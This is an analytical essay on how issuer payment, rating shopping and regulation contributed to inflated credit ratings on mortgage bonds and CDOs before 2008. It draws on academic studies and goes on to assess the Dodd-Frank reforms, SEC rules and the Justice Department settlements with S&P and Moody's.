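Rating shopping can inflate ratings even if every analyst is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, modelled agencies whose estimates contain random errors but are right on average. The issuer sees several estimates and publishes only the highest. The published ratings are too high on average because the issuer tends to choose an agency that overestimated the bond's quality.

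If the agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed, this bias averages about 0.56 standard deviations for the best of two estimates, 0.85 for the best of three and 1.16 for the best of five. Suppose the correct cushion is 20 percent and the agencies' estimates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An arranger who picks the lowest of three estimates will get a cushion of about 18.3 percent on average. If the standard deviation is only 0.2 points, the average is about 19.8 percent, so the arranger gains little by shopping around.

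Skreta and Veldkamp expect more ratings shopping for complex securities because honest agencies disagree more about them. Adding agencies makes the problem worse, since the issuer has more ratings to choose from. The result depends on investors failing to allow for this selection. Investors could subtract the expected bias if they knew that the issuer had consulted three agencies, but they would need to know about the ratings it rejected.

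Requiring two ratings weakens the effect. If the arranger drops the strictest of three agencies and satisfies both of the others, the cushion matches the middle estimate, which is right on average. Market shares also suggest that arrangers seldom dropped either of the two largest agencies from a whole deal. Moody's rated well over 90 percent of CDOs, and Raiter said S&P's share of RMBS was often 92 percent or more.

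Shopping among honest opinions therefore probably explains only part of the problem for AAA tranches. There, the threat of being dropped could push an agency to cater to the arranger, even if the arranger never carried out the threat. Shopping was easier for junior tranches, which Moody's sometimes did not rate. Its chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told his managers in September 2007 that S&P and Fitch "went nuts" on such tranches in 2004 and 2005, though he was describing competitors.

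### When leniency pays

The agencies' usual answer to concerns about their fees was that nobody would buy ratings from a firm with a record of bad ones. Lynch doubts that this protects investors, since the same firms gain or lose profits according to whether they can attract issuers. Whether reputation is enough depends on the amounts involved. For an agency interested only in profit, leniency pays when

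*fee gained > probability of detection × future profit lost*

Suppose a lenient rating earns the agency a fee of 1, and detection would cost it future profits worth 20 today. The agency gains from leniency if the chance of detection is below 1 divided by 20, or 5 percent. At 4 percent the expected loss is 0.8, which is less than the fee, but at 6 percent it is 1.2, so the agency does better to rate honestly.

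The threshold changes with the terms of the deal, as these invented cases show.

| Situation | Fee gained | Future profit lost | Leniency pays if detection is less likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deal | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| The agency receives 0.4 even if it issues no rating | 0.6 | 20 | 3% |
| Refusal would also lose three later deals | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Half the lost profit survives because clients have few alternatives | 1 | 10 | 10% |
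| Ten lenient ratings that one event would expose together | 10 | 20 | 50% |

The last row is especially relevant to mortgages, because a general fall in house prices exposes many bad ratings together. An agency can lose its reputation only once, so after it has issued several lenient ratings, another one earns a full fee and adds very little to the agency's expected loss.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models a rating agency's trade-off between earning fees for good ratings and protecting its future profits. The agency learns something about whether an investment is good or bad and offers the issuer a rating, which the issuer can buy or refuse. Some investors take the rating at face value, while others understand the agency's incentives. The more trusting investors there are, the more the issuer gains from a good rating and the more the agency can charge for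 one. If the agency calls a bad investment good and the investment fails, the agency loses future profits.

Their model predicts more rating inflation in a boom, when trusting investors are common and few investments fail soon enough to damage the agency. Competition can increase the inflation by giving the issuer another agency to try. In terms of the rule, a boom both raises the fee and lowers the chance of detection. The mortgage market before 2007 fits this description well, because rising house prices hid bad loans and many investors relied on the rating.

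Concern for reputation can fail to keep an agency honest even without competition. *Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models a single agency that is either committed to honesty or interested only in profit. Investors cannot tell which, so they judge it by its record. An agency that wants only profit has a reason to be honest while it builds trust, and may then exploit that trust by becoming lax.

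The model predicts that an agency will stay honest if it earns most of its income outside complex products, for example by rating ordinary companies, because a scandal over those products would put that income at risk. If complex products supply most of its income, the model predicts that the agency will be lax at least some of the time, and that trust may collapse and recover in cycles. According to Raiter, structured finance at S&P had become a major source of revenue and profit for its parent company, McGraw-Hill, by 2004.

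Evidence is mixed on how much future profit the agencies stood to lose from rating mistakes. Fons wrote in a 2008 paper that such mistakes had not materially hurt the agencies and had often been followed by more demand for ratings. Regulation helps explain this, because banks that distrusted the large agencies still needed ratings from someone. But the Subcommittee reports that shares in Moody's and in McGraw-Hill fell nearly 70 percent between January 2007 and January 2009. The whole stock market also fell heavily, so only part of that loss can reflect damaged reputations.

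The decision-makers could have had shorter time horizons than the company. A manager who lost market share might be out of a job within the year, while a bad rating might take several years to fail. In December 2006 an S&P employee called the CDO market a monster and hoped everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". The email was a joke and cannot establish a motive by itself, but it describes how someone could benefit even if the agency eventually did not. The rule also assumes that staff recognise leniency when they choose it. Many apparently believed their ratings were sound and would have thought a damaging failure very unlikely.

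### Ratings bought for their regulatory value

These models treat a rating as information, but a bank may also want a high rating because the law lets it do more with a highly rated bond. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models an agency whose ratings serve both purposes and assumes that investors understand the agency's incentives. Suppose a rule requires a bank to hold $8 million of its own capital against $100 million of BBB bonds but only $2 million against $100 million of AAA bonds. An AAA rating frees $6 million for other uses, even if the bank thinks the bonds deserve BBB. The bank will therefore pay more for the bonds if they are rated AAA, and the issuer can pass some of that gain to the agency as a fee.

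When a high rating brings only a small regulatory advantage, the agency has a reason to study bonds carefully, because investors pay for the information. A moderate advantage can make ratings more or less informative, but it always increases the volume of highly rated bonds. Once the advantage is large enough, the agency earns more by handing out high ratings than by finding out which bonds deserve them. Concern for its reputation does little to prevent this, because buyers who wanted the regulatory benefit still get it.

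This account helps explain why a bank with its own analysts might buy AAA bonds it doubted. It explains less well why many other buyers relied on the agencies to judge the bonds for them. Both kinds of buyer could be in the market at once, and an arranger whose bonds were rated AAA could sell to either.

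## How far ratings were inflated, and how much payment explains

After 2007 the agencies lowered their ratings on most AAA mortgage bonds, but investors who held those bonds to the end usually lost little money. Investors in AAA bonds from mortgage CDOs typically lost more than half their money. Issuers paid for both kinds of rating, so an explanation based on fees has to account for the difference in losses.

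### Downgrades and losses

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 final report found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) reports that the ratings of subprime and Alt-A bonds of all grades issued from 2005 onwards fell by 3 to 10 notches on average, depending on the year of issue. A notch is the smallest step on the rating scale, such as from AA+ to AA. Ten notches take a bond from AAA to just below investment grade.

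AAA mortgage bonds lost much less. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) tracked payments through the end of 2013 on RMBS without a government guarantee. By then, the bonds first rated AAA had lost 2.3 percent on average, and those backed by subprime loans had done better than the rest.

A 2.3 percent loss is still bad for a AAA bond. At Fitch's annual default rate of 0.02 percent for AAA corporate bonds, about 0.12 percent would default over six years. Investors would therefore lose at most 0.12 percent, roughly a nineteenth of what the mortgage bonds lost. But a rating is a statement about probability, so losses in a single severe crisis are not enough to determine whether it was wrong.

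CDO investors fared far worse. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) identified 727 CDOs backed by mortgage bonds and similar securities, which raised $641 billion between 1999 and 2007. It put their total loss at $420 billion, or 65 percent. Investors had suffered 71 percent of that loss by March 2011, and the paper estimated the rest from the value of the remaining collateral. Senior AAA tranches lost an average of 55 percent and junior AAA tranches 80 percent, with the typical junior AAA tranche losing everything. CDOs issued in 2004 lost 44 percent of their value, and those issued in 2007 lost 84 percent.

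The two sets of losses are compatible because CDOs mostly held the lower slices of mortgage pools. In an average subprime deal, the pool had to lose 23 percent before the AAA bonds lost anything, but a loss of 8 percent was enough to wipe out the BBB bonds. Suppose every pool loses 15 percent. The AAA mortgage bonds pay in full, while the BBB bonds pay nothing. A CDO that holds only those BBB bonds receives nothing, so its AAA investors lose everything, however much of the CDO ranks below them. Forecasters in early 2007 mostly expected subprime pools to lose 3 to 5 percent, so losses only 3 to 5 percentage points higher would wipe out the BBB bonds.

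CDOs also multiplied the exposure to subprime bonds, because several CDOs could take on the risk of the same bond through credit default swaps, contracts whose payments depend on whether a particular bond fails. One mistaken BBB rating could therefore damage many AAA ratings. Cordell and colleagues found that about 5,500 BBB subprime bonds appeared nearly 37,000 times in CDOs. These bonds were worth $64 billion at issue but accounted for $140 billion of CDO collateral.

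### From the agency's model to the final rating

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, looked for inflation by comparing a leading agency's ratings with its own calculations. For each of 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, they compared the share of the deal that the agency's model supported at AAA with the share that the agency rated AAA.

In a 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang reported an average difference of 12.1 percentage points between the share of a deal the agency rated AAA and the share its model supported. The agency raised the AAA share in 84 percent of its adjustments, and it added the most to deals where the model supported the least. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model-supported shares, the model supported 42.6 percent on average and the agency granted 69.4 percent. In the highest fifth, the agency granted 85.3 percent, with almost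 no adjustment.

An agency might have good reasons to add to the model's figure, such as insurance on the bonds, extra collateral or an experienced manager. Griffin and Tang tested these reasons and found that they did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later. If analysts had been correcting the model's mistakes, larger adjustments should not have predicted more downgrades.

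The agency also failed to apply its own definition of AAA. Until the end of March 2007, more than nine in ten AAA tranches met only its AA standard for default risk. Using the looser standard added about 2.7 percentage points to the AAA share, much less than the adjustments did. Around 1 April 2007 the agency began holding most new CDOs to the AAA standard, so it was evidently able to apply it. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB if the agency had followed its model and its standards throughout, and that the higher ratings were worth about $94 million per CDO.

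These comparisons don't show why the analysts were generous. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* offers a better clue because it compares Moody's with S&P. Each agency raised ratings above its own model's results when the other's assumptions were more lenient. The two disagreed widely about default correlations and even about the quality of the collateral, yet they typically gave AAA to tranches of the same size. These adjustments look more like attempts to keep the business than responses to better information, though a rival's leniency might occasionally reflect such information.

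*Rating Shopping or Catering?* also found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If arrangers had only shopped for ratings, the tranches with one rating should have defaulted more often, since the missing rating may be one that the arranger disliked. Ashcraft and colleagues report that an earlier study by Benmelech and Dlugosz did find more frequent downgrades among securities rated by a single agency. Both practices probably occurred, but catering fits the evidence on AAA tranches better.

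### Standards during the mortgage boom

The size of the cushion alone does not measure how strict an RMBS rating is, because a cushion that stays at 20 percent while the loans become riskier is a lower standard. Ashcraft and colleagues separated cushion size from strictness using 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals, which contained 12.1 million loans and made up nearly 90 percent of such deals issued from 2001 to 2007.

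Their model predicted each loan's chance of falling seriously behind within a year from facts such as the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the house's value, and recent local house prices. To avoid hindsight, they re-estimated it for each half-year of deals, using only data from before those deals. They kept it simpler than the agencies' models.

Adjusted for risk, cushions grew from 2001 to 2004 and then shrank significantly from early 2005 to mid-2007. Over the later period the loans became much riskier, but the AAA share of a typical deal stayed about the same. The cushions shrank while the market was at its peak, with banks issuing around 250 deals a quarter.

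Michael Kanef, who ran the structured finance group at Moody's, told the Senate in 2007 that the agency had raised its loss expectations and cushions by about 30 percent between 2003 and 2006. This is compatible with the decline that Ashcraft and colleagues found, because the cushions could have grown more slowly than the risk.

Issuers paid for ratings throughout these seven years, so the payment arrangement alone cannot explain why standards rose and then fell. The timing matches theories in which agencies relax their standards when there is a lot of new business to win. It also fits other explanations, such as overworked analysts or optimism about house prices that grew with the boom. Ashcraft and colleagues do not regard their results as conclusive about incentives.

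Cushions also shrank in bonds backed by mortgages on commercial buildings, which makes it harder to blame the decline entirely on mistakes about subprime households. Cohen (2011), in *Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market*, examined whether shopping could explain the decline in these bonds' cushions between 2001 and 2007, allowing for differences in credit risk. According to Ashcraft and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper found that cushions varied with measures of the incentive to shop, including each agency's market share.

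### Large issuers and repeat clients

If fees influence ratings, agencies should be most lenient with the clients who bring them the most business. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) tested for this leniency using the interest that investors demanded. Investors should demand more interest on an issuer's AAA bonds if they believe those bonds are riskier than other AAA bonds.

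From 2004 to 2006, investors did demand more interest from large issuers. The trade publication HousingWire reports that the yield spread, the extra interest a bond pays over a safe benchmark, was about 10 percent higher on large issuers' bonds than on small issuers' bonds with similar ratings. If a small issuer paid 1 percentage point above the benchmark, a large one paid about 1.1 points. The large issuers' bonds from these years also later lost more of their market value.

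Large issuers may have sold riskier or more complicated deals without receiving any favours. Ashcraft and colleagues point out that an early version of the study could not control for the underlying loans or the structure of each deal. The higher interest rates are also evidence that some investors recognised the problem, though they probably allowed for only part of it. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) presents preliminary evidence that prices followed ratings more closely than they should have, given how well the ratings predicted defaults.

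Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, found that agencies gave better ratings to the issuers that brought them more business, even after controlling for lasting differences between issuers and for many measures of credit risk. The advantage was larger for very complex deals and for deals issued during the credit boom.

This is probably the strongest evidence that client concentration mattered, because an issuer's general riskiness or reputation would not produce the pattern. It is still hard to tell whether agencies favoured good clients or issuers brought more deals to agencies that already rated them generously. Either is possible because issuers choose their agency.

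### Tests on ordinary corporate bonds

The effect of payment is easier to see in corporate bonds, which lack the complications of pooled mortgages. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose by only about a fifth of a rating category when it began charging companies.

Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency that subscribers pay. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to reflect a rising risk of default. Late downgrades benefit the companies being rated, so the delay may be a favour to the companies that pay Moody's.

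The two agencies differed in more than who paid them, so there is also an innocent explanation. Agencies say investors want stable ratings, and many deliberately try to look past temporary changes in the economy. Rapid Ratings also relied on statistical analysis of company accounts, and because it was not an NRSRO, its downgrades did not force regulated investors to respond.

*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines what happened when competition increased but the payment arrangement stayed the same. It studies Fitch's growth as a third competitor, which was greater in some industries than in others. As Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings were rising for other reasons, which would weaken the result. But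 if the result is right, an issuer-paid agency is more lenient when its clients can switch to a competitor.

### Explanations other than payment

The assumption that different mortgage bonds would rarely fail together could have produced most of the CDO losses even if rating agencies had not favoured their clients. This assumption was more reasonable when CDOs held a wide mix of assets. In 1999 and 2000, mortgage-related securities made up 21 percent of the collateral in the CDOs that Cordell and colleagues studied. By 2006, subprime bonds and other CDOs dominated the collateral. Each subprime bond already contained loans from many states, so buying bonds from several banks added little diversification.

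Cordell and colleagues also compared 1,840 AAA CDO bonds by which agencies had rated them. The three largest groups, which contained 94 percent of the rated bonds, did not differ significantly in performance. The researchers take this as a sign that the agencies' models were much alike. The result is consistent with a shared mistake, but also with agencies matching one another's leniency.

The banks' own losses are clearer evidence of a mistake. Cordell and colleagues asked whether the worst CDOs came from banks that were betting against mortgages, such as Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, or from banks that owned a lot of CDOs. Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS had the worst records after allowing for the type of deal, and all four lost heavily on CDOs, often on senior tranches they had kept. Individual bankers could still profit from deals that hurt their employers, but these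 banks do not seem to have known that the AAA ratings were worthless.

Lack of data on falling house prices is a weaker excuse for the later deals. Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, wrote in 2009 that its assumptions drew on data going back to the Great Depression and that almost nobody expected such steep declines. But in 2005 analysts at Lehman Brothers warned that new BBB subprime bonds could be downgraded without any fall in house prices, if growth slowed to 5 percent by the end of the year. The agencies were giving AAA ratings to CDOs built from these bonds.

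False loan data made the losses worse, but the agencies could have noticed the pattern. Ashcraft and colleagues found that, in every year from 2001 to 2007, deals with many low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave little or no proof of income, did worse than their ratings suggested. Performance data published before the crisis already showed this. An honest agency might miss fraud in one deal, but it should eventually have asked for larger cushions against losses when the same kind of deal kept underperforming.

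Regulation gave investors a reason to want high ratings whether or not they were accurate. Ashcraft and colleagues describe a test by Kisgen and Strahan (2009), who studied the Canadian agency DBRS after the SEC made it an NRSRO, which changed how investors could use its ratings under the law. Prices of bonds that DBRS had already rated then moved in the direction of its ratings. The issuer's fee and choice of agency help explain why an agency would supply the AAA grades that investors wanted.

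The agencies can also argue that their ratings still ranked risk correctly, which is partly true for RMBS. Among deals issued at the same time, those with larger cushions generally contained loans that performed worse, so the ratings were informative. But deals whose borrowers had low credit scores and large loans relative to their house values did worse than their ratings suggested, even though the agencies had this information. In CDOs, the agency that Griffin and Tang studied weakened its model's ranking by making the largest additions to the deals that ranked lowest in the model. A bank that invests in these securities must also hold enough capital against losses, so it needs the ratings to get the level of risk right as well as the order.

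### Why corporate ratings held up better

Companies also paid for their ratings, and most of those ratings held up during the crisis. According to S&P's annual default studies, fewer than one in 200 companies with investment-grade ratings at the start of 2008 or 2009 defaulted during the year. Enron did keep an investment-grade rating until days before its bankruptcy in 2001, and Lehman Brothers still had one when it failed in 2008, but nothing in the corporate market resembled the collapse of AAA CDOs.

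Rating a single company was easier partly because the analyst did not need to estimate how often thousands of borrowers would default together. The agencies also had decades of data on corporate defaults, spanning several recessions, and could compare their views with published accounts and share prices. An analyst therefore had less room to favor a client without someone noticing.

Companies also gained less from a little leniency than arrangers did. An extra notch saves a manufacturer a little interest, whereas an arranger could use any relaxation of the criteria to create more AAA bonds. Griffin and Tang note that CDO tranches were often at the edge of a rating, where even a small concession mattered. No single company supplied enough business to pressure an agency as a large investment bank could.

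CDOs backed by loans to companies help separate these reasons, because they show that issuer payment and complexity did not lead to heavy losses where the underlying assets held up. These CDOs were complicated, issuers paid for their ratings, and a few banks arranged many of them, yet their AAA tranches had almost no losses in the crisis. The loans had a longer record and came from companies in many industries, so the assumption that most would not fail together proved much more accurate than it did for subprime mortgages.

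### How much payment explains

A simplified calculation suggests how much of the damage came from the agencies' adjustments. On average, a CDO built mainly from BBB subprime bonds had a 25 percent cushion beneath its AAA tranches. Suppose the agency had left out the average adjustment that Griffin and Tang found and demanded a cushion of 37.1 percent instead. The table gives the loss to AAA investors at three levels of loss on the whole CDO. The second level is the average in Cordell and colleagues' sample, and the third is the average for deals issued in 2007.

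| Loss on the whole CDO | AAA loss with a 25% cushion | AAA loss with a 37.1% cushion |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.7% | None |
| 65% | 53.3% | 44.4% |
| 84% | 78.7% | 74.6% |

The larger cushion would have protected AAA investors in a moderate downturn, but in the actual crisis they would still have lost close to half their money, and about three-quarters on the 2007 deals. Most of the AAA losses on these CDOs therefore came from the collateral and from models that underestimated how badly it could perform, rather than from the adjustments analysts made afterwards.

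The calculation probably understates the effect of fees. Griffin and Tang's average covers many kinds of CDO, and the adjustments to the riskiest deals were more than twice that average. Stricter ratings would have made many CDOs unprofitable, so banks might never have issued them. Competition for fees also affected the models: S&P managers delayed a new model to protect market share and declined to pay for better ones. The correlation mistakes, though, seem to have come mainly from neglect and from too little evidence about falling prices. We can't tell from these studies what share of the losses would have been avoided if someone else had paid for the ratings.

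Payment had a modest measured effect where it was more or less the only influence. S&P's corporate ratings rose by a fraction of a category, and even that rise may partly reflect better information. The large distortions appeared where issuers could also choose among agencies, where a few clients controlled much of the business, and where the work left enough room for judgement to hide an inflated rating. Rules that rewarded AAA ratings made inflation more valuable. These conditions explain why an agency would inflate a CDO rating by several grades but would rarely do the same for a company. Explaining why AAA investors lost so much also requires the fall in house prices and the mistaken belief that BBB mortgage bonds would not all fail at once.

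## What the Dodd-Frank Act changed in the United States

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 as its main response to the financial crisis. In the Act, Congress found that inaccurate ratings of structured products (pooled securities such as RMBS and CDOs) "contributed significantly to the mismanagement of risks" by financial institutions and investors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*, some observers considered the part of the Act containing the rating provisions the most significant change to American securities law since the 1930s.

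The Act still allowed issuers to pay for their own ratings. Congress ordered several studies of alternatives (University of Cincinnati College of Law). One concerned a board that would assign rating agencies to deals, but the SEC never created the board. In March 2026, Egan-Jones, which competes with the large issuer-paid agencies, still described payment by issuers as the "overwhelming majority model".

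Congress and the SEC let issuers keep paying agencies for ratings. But they restricted who inside an agency may influence a rating, gave outsiders more information to check ratings against, reduced the legal weight of ratings, and tried to make agencies easier to sue.

### Sales staff, departing analysts and dominant clients

Dodd-Frank directed the SEC to stop sales and marketing considerations from influencing ratings. The SEC adopted its main rules four years later, in August 2014. They bar an agency from issuing a rating if anyone who helps determine it, or who develops the method behind it, also takes part in selling or is influenced by sales considerations. No such rule existed in August 2004, when S&P managers met to discuss changing their CDO criteria because of lost deals.

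The SEC has enforced the rule a few times. Morningstar Credit Ratings paid $3.5 million in 2020 over analysts who had pitched to prospective clients. In November 2022 S&P agreed to pay $20 million over a 2017 deal backed by large home loans. S&P had given the issuer preliminary feedback that contained a calculation error, and its commercial staff then pressed the analysts to produce a rating consistent with that feedback. Neither company admitted or denied the SEC's findings. S&P reported the problem itself, which suggests that its internal controls worked better than in 2006, but its commercial staff were evidently still trying to influence ratings.

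Analysts who hope to work for a client have a reason to be lenient. When an analyst leaves for an issuer, underwriter or sponsor whose bonds the analyst recently helped to rate, the Dodd-Frank Act requires the agency to review the analyst's work on those ratings from the previous year and revise any that the conflict influenced. The temptation is real, but it was minor in the record of the mortgage boom, where most of the documented pressure fell on people who wanted to keep their jobs.

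A rule that the SEC adopted in 2007, under an earlier reform law, bars a rating agency from issuing or maintaining a rating for a client that supplied 10 percent or more of the agency's net revenue in the last fiscal year. The SEC (2026) says it considered this a "very high" threshold, beyond which an agency would find it difficult to remain impartial.

Suppose a small agency earns $30 million a year, $2 million of it from one insurer. If the insurer orders another $2 million of ratings, it pays $4 million of the agency's $32 million, or 12.5 percent. That is over the 10 percent limit, so the agency must stop rating for it. An agency with $2 billion in revenue would reach the limit only if the same client paid it $200 million. Because the rule counts the whole firm's revenue, a mortgage group at a large agency could depend on one bank for a third of its fees while the firm stayed far below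 10 percent. The rule therefore does little about the kind of leverage that banks had before 2008.

In 2011 and 2012 the SEC also exempted Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) and Morningstar from the limit while they built businesses rating bonds backed by commercial mortgages. Only a few banks arranged these deals, so each had unusual power as a client, and a new agency could hardly avoid relying on one of them. The SEC wanted more competition and extended both exemptions twice.

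### Yearly examinations

Dodd-Frank also gave the SEC an Office of Credit Ratings, which opened in 2012. Its staff must examine every NRSRO at least once a year. Each examination covers eight areas, including conflicts of interest, internal controls, the compliance officer's work, complaints, and whether the rating agency follows its own methods (SEC, 2025). The staff send the rating agency their findings in writing and can refer serious matters to the SEC's enforcement division. Separate provisions, reproduced by Counsel Stack, required the SEC to set training standards for analysts and to make rating agencies test analysts' knowledge.

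Carrier Management (2013) reported that early SEC examinations found one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods, and four smaller agencies had not separated analysts from the business side. All three large agencies and six smaller ones had kept inadequate records of rating actions. The SEC did not name the firms, so investors could not take their business elsewhere.

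Record-keeping remained a problem. In September 2024 six rating agencies agreed to pay more than $49 million in total because staff had discussed ratings business in texts and other messages that the agencies did not preserve. Moody's and S&P paid $20 million each.

SEC examiners are not allowed to judge whether a rating is right. The 2006 law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, and Dodd-Frank kept that prohibition. The SEC says that its staff do not assess the quality of an agency's models or ratings, and that registration is not a "seal of approval". Before the crisis, S&P used a correlation figure for mortgage securities that proved much too low, but the figure could have passed such an examination if S&P had documented it and applied it consistently. There is a good argument for the prohibition, because a government that approved rating methods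 might push every agency towards the same mistake. But it limits the yearly examination to checking procedure, and the largest CDO losses came from mistaken assumptions.

### Opening deal data to other agencies

Before the crisis, an agency that lost a mortgage deal usually lacked the loan data to publish a competing opinion. In 2009, shortly before Dodd-Frank, the SEC amended Rule 17g-5 to address this. An arranger that hires an agency to rate a structured product must post everything it gives that agency on a password-protected website. Other NRSROs can then use the same data to rate the bond without being hired.

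In principle this counters rating shopping, because an agency that the arranger rejected as too strict can publish its rating anyway.

Agencies have issued very few unsolicited ratings under the rule. The work is expensive, nobody pays for it, and a harsh rating may annoy an arranger who could hire the agency next month. To discourage agencies from browsing competitors' deals for commercial purposes, the SEC also required any agency that looks at ten or more deals in a year to rate at least a tenth of them. An agency that looked at 50 deals would have to issue at least five unpaid ratings and keep them up to date. Agencies have sometimes preferred to publish critical commentary on deals they did not rate, which costs less and may still warn investors.

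The 2014 rules also require an agency to publish a form with each rating that sets out its main assumptions, the limits of its data, any outside checks of the underlying loans and who paid for the rating. Agencies must publish the history of their ratings and how often bonds at each grade defaulted. A diligent investor can now compare agencies' records, though a record built up in good years is little help in judging a new kind of bond.

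### Taking ratings out of federal rules

Section 939A addressed the complaint that regulators had given rating agencies a captive market. It required every federal agency to review its rules within a year, remove references to credit ratings and substitute another standard of creditworthiness.

For banks, this largely undid the policy that began in 1936. Under rules issued in 2012, a bank must decide for itself whether a bond is investment grade, meaning that the issuer has adequate capacity to make its payments over the life of the bond. Regulators also stopped using ratings to set the capital that banks must hold against pooled securities. Many banks now use a formula based on how much loss the tranches below theirs can absorb, the capital requirement for the underlying loans and the share of those loans in trouble. In 2013 the SEC removed ratings from the net capital rule, for which it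 had created the NRSRO category in 1975. It removed them from its rules for money-market funds in 2015.

Removing the references did not end the large agencies' dominance. Moody's, S&P and Fitch still account for roughly 95 percent of outstanding NRSRO ratings, according to figures in Swedroe's *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*. Investment funds and lenders write rating requirements into their own contracts, and many foreign bank rules still use ratings. Investors may also simply find ratings useful. Partnoy's account of ratings as a regulatory license implies a larger decline, but the license never fully disappeared, because Section 939A does not bind the state regulators who oversee insurers.

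### Why agencies stayed out of the prospectus

When an accountant or engineer lets an issuer cite their expert work in a prospectus, investors can sue if that work proves materially false, and the expert must then show that they investigated reasonably. Until 2010, SEC Rule 436(g) exempted NRSROs from this liability. Dodd-Frank repealed the exemption with immediate effect.

An issuer now needed the agency's written consent to include its rating in a prospectus, and the large agencies refused to give it. Their refusal immediately stopped new public offerings of asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by assets such as car loans. SEC rules required the prospectus to disclose a rating if the sale depended on one, but arrangers could not print the rating without consent. Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, was among the companies affected.

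On 22 July 2010, the day after the Act became law, SEC staff sent Ford Motor Credit a no-action letter, a written assurance that they would not recommend enforcement if the company left the ratings out of its prospectus. The assurance was to last six months, but in November the staff extended it until further notice. Agencies kept rating the bonds and investors kept using the ratings, but the ratings no longer appeared in the prospectus.

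The SEC had a sensible reason to give way, since a frozen market for car loans would have hurt borrowers who had nothing to do with the crisis. But Congress had made the agencies liable for a statement they could refuse to make, and they escaped that liability because investors kept demanding ratings and the market could not do without the agencies on short notice.

Another provision of the Act made fraud suits somewhat easier to bring. An investor seeking damages must plead facts strongly suggesting that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed either to investigate the bond reasonably or to have an independent source verify the facts. This standard targets the agencies' pre-crisis habit of accepting loan data without checking it. The investor must still show recklessness, which is much harder than showing that a rating was wrong.

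### The Justice Department settlements

The largest penalties for pre-crisis ratings came from an older law. In February 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P under a 1989 statute on fraud affecting federally insured banks. S&P argued that its promises of independence were "puffery", too vague for anyone to rely on, but a federal judge rejected the defence later that year.

S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, half to the Justice Department and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. In a signed statement of facts, it admitted that business concerns had affected decisions about its rating models, and that it had continued to issue high ratings even as it became more aware of problems with the securities. It did not admit breaking the law. S&P also withdrew its claim that the government had sued in retaliation for its 2011 downgrade of US government debt.

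Moody's settled in January 2017 for about $864 million, with $437.5 million going to the Justice Department and the rest to 21 states and the District of Columbia. It acknowledged that, without telling the public, it had rated some structured products by a more lenient standard than the one it had published for its top grade. Moody's admitted no violation of law, but it agreed to measures that included keeping commercial staff out of rating decisions.

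These admissions strengthen the evidence in the emails that Senate investigators collected, because both companies had lawyers and good reason to concede as little as possible. They establish that commercial motives influenced S&P's methods and that Moody's departed from its stated standard. Neither settlement established how much this raised the ratings, or that staff generally believed the ratings were false. The penalties had little to do with Dodd-Frank, because the Justice Department relied on a law passed in 1989.

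### Did ratings become more accurate?

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings before and after July 2010. Agencies gave lower ratings after the Act, but the ratings did not predict default any better. The agencies issued more false warnings, meaning speculative-grade ratings on companies that did not default within a year. Bond and share prices also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that investors learned less from them.

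The paper's explanation is that agencies became afraid of being blamed. An agency attracts far more criticism when a highly rated company fails than when a poorly rated one survives, so a greater threat of liability can make it strict regardless of the evidence. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P therefore had more reputation to protect.

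The study is limited as an assessment of Dodd-Frank in two ways. Its data end in 2012, before the SEC adopted the rules on sales influence on ratings, so it mainly measures how agencies responded to the new law and the prospect of lawsuits. It also covers only corporate bonds, whose ratings had not been inflated much. Greater caution could improve the ratings of complicated pooled bonds even if it makes corporate ratings slightly worse.

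Flynn and Ghent's *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* (2018) found that agencies that began rating commercial mortgage bonds after the crisis gave higher ratings than the established agencies, which became more generous themselves as the newcomers gained market share. Becker and Milbourn found a similar pattern when Fitch expanded in corporate ratings. These results suggest that the competition created by the SEC's exemptions for KBRA and Morningstar made ratings more lenient, though investors may have gained from having more opinions to compare.

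In 2011 S&P withdrew preliminary ratings from a large commercial mortgage deal at the last minute because of doubts about how it had applied its method, and arrangers largely stopped hiring it for such deals. Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, found that S&P then eased its standards relative to other agencies and recovered some of the lost business. The damage to its reputation seems to have led S&P to offer clients easier ratings rather than stricter ones.

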